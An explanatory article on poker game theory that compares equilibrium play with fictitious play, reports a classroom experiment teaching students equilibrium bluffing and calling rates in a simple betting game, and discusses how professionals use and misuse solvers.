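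People have much more reason to improve against a computer that uses fictitious play than against one that plays the equilibrium. In the one-bet game, if Ann plays the equilibrium and Bob calls 70% of the time, he still averages 25 chips a deal and can't tell that his frequency is wrong. If Ann uses fictitious play, she soon stops bluffing, and his average falls to 15. Failure to find the right frequency against an equilibrium opponent is therefore weak evidence that people can't learn it, while failure against fictitious play is much stronger evidence.

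### Does it help to be told the equilibrium?

Equilibrium play can be good advice even when it poorly predicts how people play. If people bluff and call at the wrong rates, Bob's guarantee still holds, because it covers every way that Ann might play. Their errors affect only how much more he could have won by adjusting. In the laboratory, that amount averaged about a cent a hand against experienced players, but it was much higher against people who never varied their play. Against a novice who always bet a king, always calling would have wiped out the small blind's whole advantage.

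Khan, in *Using a simple poker game to introduce mixed strategies in game theory*, tested the advice on 33 mathematics students. Two players each put in a chip. One, the bettor, draws a card and either folds or bets another chip. The other has no card and either folds or calls. The bettor wins with a 9 or higher. Before any teaching, the bettors lost 8 chips over 455 hands, or about 0.02 chips a hand. Most of the bettors who made a profit had bluffed.

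The class then worked out the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with 29% of losing cards, the caller calls 67% of the time, and the bettor wins 0.23 of a chip per hand. The students randomised using the seconds on a watch or phone. A bettor with a losing card bluffed if the last digit was 3, 6 or 9. When they played again, the bettors won 0.36 of a chip per hand.

Bettors who bluff 29% of the time average 0.23 whatever the callers do, because the equilibrium bluffing rate makes calling and folding equally good. Khan attributes the excess over 0.23 to callers who ignored the advice and called too often because they tried to spot bluffs, but that can't fully explain it. Either the bettors were lucky or they also bluffed less than they should have. The improvement on the first round is still large, and a bettor who followed the advice could expect most of it.

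The callers ended up worse off than before the lesson because their opponents had learned to bluff. Playing their half of the equilibrium could only limit their losses to 0.23 a hand. Someone who plays against untaught opponents may do better than the equilibrium guarantees, but may lose that advantage if those opponents take the same lesson.

According to Scientific American, professionals memorise the plays that solvers recommend for common situations and look for general principles in the rarer ones. The former professional Liv Boeree says that a player who faced the best at high stakes without solvers would "get eaten alive", and that most players who rejected solvers were left behind.

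Professionals adjust to their opponents rather than copying the solver exactly. Some teachers recommend starting a tournament close to equilibrium and exploiting opponents only after watching them for a while. The former professional Igor Kurganov says he adjusts less when he thinks his opponents are at least as good as he is, which matches Galfond's rule. These are players' own accounts and give no frequencies, so they show what professionals aim to do but not how far they depart from the solver or how much they earn by it.

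Galfond warns that many players misuse solvers by looking up the hands they lost after a session, finding that their play matches the solver's strategy, and moving on. If Bob calls a large bet with a bluff-catcher and loses, the solver can show that an equilibrium strategy would sometimes call there, but not whether his opponent Ann was bluffing often enough to make the call profitable.
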